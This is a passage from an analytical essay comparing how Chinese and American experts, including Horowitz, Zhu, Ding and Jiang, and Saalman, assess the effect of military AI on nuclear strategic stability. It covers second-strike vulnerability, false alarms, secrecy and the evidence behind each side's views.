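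Chinese and American authors also cite some of the same works. Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania, who directed a Pentagon office for emerging capabilities until 2024, published *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* in 2026. Horowitz and Zhu both cite a 2004 paper by Mary Cummings on automation bias. Zhu's 2023 team and Horowitz both cite a 2018 RAND Corporation study of AI and nuclear war and a Foreign Affairs article by Paul Scharre.

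Western experts draw on Chinese work much less than Chinese experts draw on Western work. Horowitz's article has more than 80 notes, and the only Chinese research cited in them is a study of overconfident company managers. Specialists such as Saalman read Chinese texts closely, but Americans can apparently still write about AI and nuclear stability in general without using them.

A hypothetical example shows how much shared reading matters. Suppose a claim has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a group of experts judging for itself endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 40 per cent of false ones. If one group endorses the claim, the chance that it is true rises to 67 per cent. If a second group independently endorses it too, the chance rises to 80 per cent. But if the second group adopts the first group's view three times out of four and judges for itself the rest of the time, its endorsement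 raises the chance only to about 69 per cent.

Repetition inside China can mislead in the same way. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, summarises a 2018 CISS report in which Chen Qi and Zhu warned that AI could force countries to choose between attacking too early and losing the war. In 2021 Zhu attributed almost the same dilemma to RAND, although the accompanying note cites a journal article by Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer and a volume from the Stockholm institute SIPRI. The 2023 review repeats the dilemma, next to references to RAND and to another article by Chen and Zhu. These are not three independent Chinese warnings, because Zhu is an author of all three and the idea is probably Western.

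Chinese authors provide much better evidence on matters they know first-hand, especially what worries Chinese officials and officers. An American study can't show whether Beijing believes its missiles would survive. Chinese experts have an interest in describing American programmes as threatening, but they are closer to the people whose beliefs matter.

The Track II dialogue with Brookings, which had held five rounds by December 2021, added some evidence of this kind. Zhu reports that experienced military and diplomatic practitioners showed concern about the two countries stumbling into a conflict neither wanted, although this wasn't the project's main subject. Zhu doesn't identify the practitioners or say which country they came from.

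At the dialogue, each side also presented a review of how its scholars defined the core terms of AI. Zhu found little disagreement overall, with clear differences over a few terms. Brookings later gave a less positive account, in which missing definitions had limited the talks. Zhu proposed a joint glossary, modelled on one that Chinese and American specialists had written for nuclear security, and the two sides later wrote glossaries. Clearer language makes agreement between the two sides easier to interpret, but regular meetings make that agreement less independent, because people who have talked for years tend to pick up each other's arguments.

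### Whose second strike is in danger

Ding and Jiang begin with the threat American AI poses to China's ability to retaliate. They argue that AI helps American weapons get through defences, makes Chinese missile bases and submarines easier to find, and improves American missile defence, all of which make an American first strike more tempting. They discuss over-trusted machines and false signals only after this, as a separate way a crisis could escalate. Zhu's 2021 report follows a similar order, starting with the attacker's advantage and ending with AI's technical flaws.

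Yuan's 2026 brief, *China and AI-Military Integration*, also presents the threat to China's second strike as Beijing's view. Yuan, who compiled the earlier bibliography with Su, cites Ding and Jiang for this, so the brief isn't a second independent source.

Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical specialist, traces this fear back decades, long before the current interest in AI. When China's long-range arsenal was very small, it kept the number of weapons secret so that an attacker could never be sure of destroying them all. As American detection improved, China turned to mobile missiles and submarines, and the United States worked on finding those too. The United States calls this effort damage limitation, meaning reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. According to the essay, American missile defence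 alarms Chinese experts most, because a first strike would leave so few Chinese weapons that a few interceptors could stop them.

That reasoning can be written as a sum:

retaliating warheads = warheads able to reach the target × share that survives − warheads intercepted

Suppose 200 Chinese warheads can reach the United States, an American attack destroys 80 per cent of them, and interceptors stop 30 of the 40 that survive, so ten get through. If AI helps American forces find more launchers and the attack destroys 85 per cent, only 30 survive and the interceptors stop them all. These numbers are invented, and real interceptors would miss some of their targets, but the example shows why even a modest improvement in American surveillance could worry Chinese planners. If China had 400 warheads, 60 would survive the more effective attack and 30 would get through, which is one reason a larger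 arsenal looks attractive to Beijing.

Horowitz also focuses on second-strike capability, but uses it to predict which countries will adopt dangerous AI. A country that is confident it could retaliate has little reason to accept an unreliable system in exchange for speed, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes of a war has more. This is how Horowitz explains why senior American officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear tasks, and why he suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation more tempting.

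In Horowitz's model, the danger also depends on when a country adopts AI. People often expect too much of a new technology at first, then trust it too little, and finally form expectations that match its performance. AI is most dangerous in the first period, when operators are least likely to look for errors. In the second, a military might reject a system that could expose false warnings. Horowitz concedes that some technologies skip these stages and that the model is only notional. Still, it suggests that the worst case is an insecure country that adopts AI when enthusiasm for it peaks.

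The two arguments can be combined into one that neither text fully spells out. American AI that threatens China's missiles would make China less secure, and an insecure China would be more willing to put unproven AI into its warning system. A false alarm could then lead to a Chinese launch against the United States. This gives Washington a selfish reason to limit AI that hunts for Chinese launchers. Ding and Jiang would have a stronger case if they had made this argument, but they ask for American restraint mainly in China's interest. They also recommend AI for China's own warning system without considering that the insecurity they describe might have shaped their advice.

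But Horowitz doubts the first step. An attacker who finds a mobile launcher also has to know where it will be when the weapon arrives. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroyed every launcher within 3 km, covering that area would take more than 40 warheads. Roads would narrow the search, but the attacker would still need to track all the launchers at once and send their positions to weapons already on the way. Horowitz is similarly sceptical about submarines. Finding even Chinese ones, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

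Chen and Zhu had partly answered this in 2018. As Saalman summarises their report, AI need only weaken the credibility of a country's retaliation, not destroy its ability to retaliate. That is a fair reply, but it implies that exaggerated accounts of American AI could do some of the damage on their own. A Chinese article that treats a pilotless tanker aircraft as part of a threat to the nuclear balance may therefore be adding to the insecurity it warns about.

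The disagreement about who is dangerous is harder to resolve, partly because the two sides worry about different dangers. Ding and Jiang worry that a strong country will be tempted to attack, whereas Horowitz worries mostly about a weak country using a bad AI system. Even if the United States were one of the safest users of AI in its own warning system, improvements in its surveillance could still be the main reason other countries take risks in theirs. Horowitz also mentions that militaries overconfident in AI surveillance might take more chances in a crisis, but gives this much less space.

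The evidence for Horowitz's prediction is thin, as Horowitz acknowledges. Russia fits it poorly, because it has a very large nuclear arsenal yet has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. It is also the one major nuclear power that hasn't stated that people will keep control of nuclear decisions. Horowitz explains Russia's interest by its weakness in conventional forces, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That may be right, but if either doubts about the second strike or conventional weakness can explain a country's interest, the theory will fit almost any country.

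Horowitz also expects insecure countries to be less willing to sign limits on AI in nuclear forces. China's 2024 understanding with Biden is only slight evidence against this, because it required so little. Saalman notes that China declined to endorse a 2024 declaration calling for human control over nuclear use, which came from a series of international summits on responsible military AI. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 again referred only to human control over "relevant weapon systems", without naming nuclear ones. Fear for its second-strike capability could explain China's position, but so could dislike of a forum that Western governments dominate.

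Horowitz suggests in a footnote that larger arsenals might reduce the need for more dangerous uses of AI. If so, the Chinese buildup that alarms Washington could make China more careful in using AI for warning. The buildup would also give the United States a reason to build more weapons, so crisis stability could improve while arms race stability worsened. Ding and Jiang, by contrast, treat the two as deteriorating together.

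### A wider idea of stability

Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting define strategic stability much more broadly. Their 2022 article in a Chinese journal of international security uses a model to examine how AI affects "compound" strategic stability (复合战略稳定). Ding and Jiang, who borrow the article's classification of theories, explain that this approach considers economic interdependence, exchanges between the two societies, political trust, crisis management and the international environment as well as the military balance. Ding and Jiang find it too loose and focus again on nuclear weapons.

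This division also exists within Chinese scholarship. The Brookings essay distinguishes a holistic school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, from a reductionist one that asks only whether anyone has an incentive to strike first or build more weapons. The holistic school has more influence among academics and diplomats. The essay suggests this may be why Chinese participants in nuclear talks often put general topics on the agenda. Americans who came to discuss warheads might easily mistake this for evasion.

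The wide view matters for nuclear warning because, under the rule given earlier for acting on an alarm, the evidence a leader needs depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Trade, trust and working diplomacy lower that likelihood, so a glitch is easier to dismiss when relations are good than during a confrontation over Taiwan. An American analysis that covers only sensors and software leaves this out. But compound stability includes so much that almost any outcome will seem to confirm it. A scholar who wants to use it would have to say in advance how much a given fall in trust adds to the risk, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

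### Why Chinese scholars write about American systems

Ding and Jiang go through American aircraft, warheads, command systems and missile defences one by one. They also name Chinese missiles, drones and electronic weapons, relying mostly on state media, but only to show that China can respond. They do not discuss how AI might fail in a Chinese warning system. They suggest that China could press all nuclear states to give up launch on warning, without mentioning that China may be building the ability to launch on warning itself.

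Saalman's February 2026 survey suggests what they could have discussed. It compares the AI functions that official documents, technical journals, news media and industry reports describe in three countries.

| Country | AI functions in nuclear or related systems | Official information |
|---|---|---|
| China | Missile guidance and manoeuvring, radar and early warning, simulation, drones | Some, far less than the United States |
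| India | Missile production, reconnaissance, recognising threat patterns, drones and underwater vehicles | Very little on nuclear uses |
| United States | Diagnostics, maintenance, prediction, managing the warhead stockpile, pilotless aircraft that fly with nuclear-capable ones | The most |

The table shows where AI might be in use, often without proof that it is. Saalman writes, for example, that AI "would" improve the precision of China's DF-26 missile, and lists several American command systems only because the US Air Force sees potential for AI in them. The opening summary states some of the Chinese entries more firmly than the detailed chapters do. The entries most relevant to warning are research projects. The China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker, began work in 2015 on using deep learning to recognise targets and combine data from several radars.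 The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders.

Some information is public, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the silence, though it must explain part of it. Scholars write about what they can cite, and an international relations scholar in Shanghai can find far more about an American bomber than about a Chinese radar. Ding and Jiang's article also came out of a Shanghai research grant for the study of AI in American nuclear weapons, so they were writing about the subject they were funded to study.

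Secrecy is the best-supported of the other explanations. China used to protect its missiles by hiding how many it had, and learning of a weakness in its warning system would help an attacker at least as much as learning that number. Experience may have reinforced this secrecy. According to the Brookings essay, China showed American nuclear scientists round its weapons laboratory and test site in the early 1990s, and the United States then withdrew its offer to host Chinese scientists in Nevada. In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and exchanges between the two countries' nuclear laboratories ended. This is one participant's account, and Americans would stress the alleged theft, but it shows why a Chinese expert might expect openness to bring trouble.

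Censorship is plausible, since the state owns the universities and supervises the journals, but neither Saalman nor the Chinese authors document an editor removing criticism of a Chinese warning system. Authors who know the limits would leave such criticism out, and this would look the same as a lack of interest. Ding and Jiang's article fits political caution better than missing data, because they found sources for China's strengths and none for its weaknesses.

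Some of these experts may believe that China's systems are safe. Zhu quotes a Chinese report to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty process, which says that China has always kept its nuclear force absolutely safe and absolutely reliable, and presents this restraint, along with personnel training, as a possible model. Zhu may well mean this praise, but it is weak evidence of what Zhu thinks because a scholar at a state university could hardly contradict the report in print. Other Chinese authors have written, without exempting China, that intelligent early warning will make false alarms harder to prevent, so not all Chinese experts share this confidence.

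American experts show some of the same one-sidedness. According to the Brookings essay, experts in both countries are highly sensitive to changes on the other side and less sensitive to changes on their own. Horowitz argues that autocratic governments may take more risks with AI because they distrust their own soldiers, and that Leninist regimes such as China would be even more inclined to use it to centralise control. The argument is logical, but Horowitz offers no evidence from a nuclear force, and it conveniently places the danger abroad. A Chinese author could reply that American companies' pursuit of profit spreads risky technology faster. Ding and Jiang come close to saying this when they argue that commercial competition will make military AI harder to control.

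Chinese experts also criticise American secrecy. American officials often promise that people will control nuclear launches, but Zhu accuses the US military of deliberately avoiding the subject of AI upgrades to aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, such as the B-2 bomber. Zhu and colleagues repeated the complaint in 2023 and concluded that the promises were not very credible. The criticism has some force because, as Saalman points out, the United States refers to human *control* for nuclear decisions but only to human *judgment* for conventional weapons, so it is unclear which standard applies to an aircraft that can carry both.

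Ding and Jiang think AI will make American forces harder to read even if Washington wants to be open. Inspectors can count silos, but software can go unnoticed on ordinary computers and change within weeks. A missile defence system with AI may look defensive but still help an attacker. They infer that uncertainty will lead each side to overestimate the threat and build more weapons than it needs. The same argument would apply to Chinese software, and American analysts have much less official information to start from.

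### Diagrams, experiments and testimony

Ding and Jiang present much of their argument as diagrams, in which arrows lead from American AI to a first strike, an escalating crisis or an arms race. Such a sequence can be persuasive because each step is plausible, but it requires every step to happen. Ding and Jiang don't estimate how likely any step is, so their diagrams are compatible with very different probabilities for the whole sequence. If each of four steps has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance that all four happen is 24 per cent. If each has a 30 per cent chance, it is below 1 per cent.

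American and European researchers have at least tried to measure some of the links, with experiments on automation bias and exercises in which officials advise a fictional leader. The results are limited, but unlike a diagram, they can show researchers something they didn't expect. In the American exercise, for example, the officials surprised the researchers by distrusting the AI.

Scholars on both sides use conceptual arguments and experiments, so the contrast isn't really between two national styles. Horowitz has run experiments, but the 2026 article is as conceptual as anything by Ding and Jiang, with a hand-drawn curve of trust over time and a statement that nobody yet has the evidence for an empirical assessment. It supports the curve with historical examples, such as the Union generals in the American Civil War who preferred muzzle-loading guns to better rifles because they were used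 to them. Chinese scholars use American experiments when they suit the argument. Zhu cites a RAND war game in which China and the United States had deployed many uncrewed systems in East Asia, lost control of a fast-moving crisis and ended up in a limited war. One war game is useful for showing that its players could reach that outcome, but it provides very little evidence of how often real governments would.

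Broad reasoning has an advantage over experiments for studying the danger Ding and Jiang describe, which arises between governments over years. An experiment can test how people respond to an AI's advice, but it can't show how Chinese planners will react to a new American missile defence, or how the US government will react to them. Ding and Jiang's method is therefore a reasonable one for their question, so long as readers treat the result as a hypothesis.

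Chinese and American experts have less equal access to testimony than to any other kind of evidence. Retired American generals and former Pentagon officials write and speak about nuclear command under their own names, and Chinese experts study what they say. Zhu quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States wouldn't give machines the authority to kill but would have to think again if its rivals did so. An American might hear this as reluctance, but a Chinese planner could read it as a conditional threat. Retired Chinese officers speak in public, as Zhou Bo did about false alarms, but rarely about how their own warning system works, so American scholars have to infer Chinese procedure from engineering journals.

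### Chinese experts who disagree

Chinese experts commonly argue that AI will probably make nuclear relations less stable, that the United States is mainly responsible, and that people must make the final decision. Not everyone accepts the first claim. According to Saalman, Chen and Zhu argued in a 2018 report that the instability AI causes is "not completely unsolvable". A country whose silos became easier to find could strengthen them. Better reconnaissance could even calm a rivalry between governments that don't trust each other by giving leaders more credible information about the other side.

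Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University made a similar case in 2022. According to Saalman, Zhang expected AI to help verify arms control agreements, make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgment. Yuan cites what appears to be the same article for the opposite point, that neither side can predict what the other's opaque AI will do and that this could make a crisis less stable. Zhang evidently held both views, as did several other Chinese authors who wrote about false alarms.

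The 2023 review by Zhu and colleagues gave more attention to dissenting views. It set out the argument that experts have overestimated the danger because armed forces adopt new technology slowly and distrust what they can't test. It described an American approval process in which submitting an application took two weeks, sharing the necessary data took six months, and getting other departments to let the software run took another six to twelve months. Zhu and colleagues concluded that such caution weakens the case that AI will upset strategic stability. They also wrote that the two sides were unlikely to reach agreement, because most participants argue from security theory and few have done empirical research. Horowitz reached almost the same judgment about the evidence three years later.

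Slow approval is only partly reassuring, because it delays a bad system without improving it. The American figures come from a 2019 report by a commission that wanted faster approval, and Saalman writes that the Trump administration has since removed several restrictions on AI. Zhu and colleagues give no comparable figures for the PLA.
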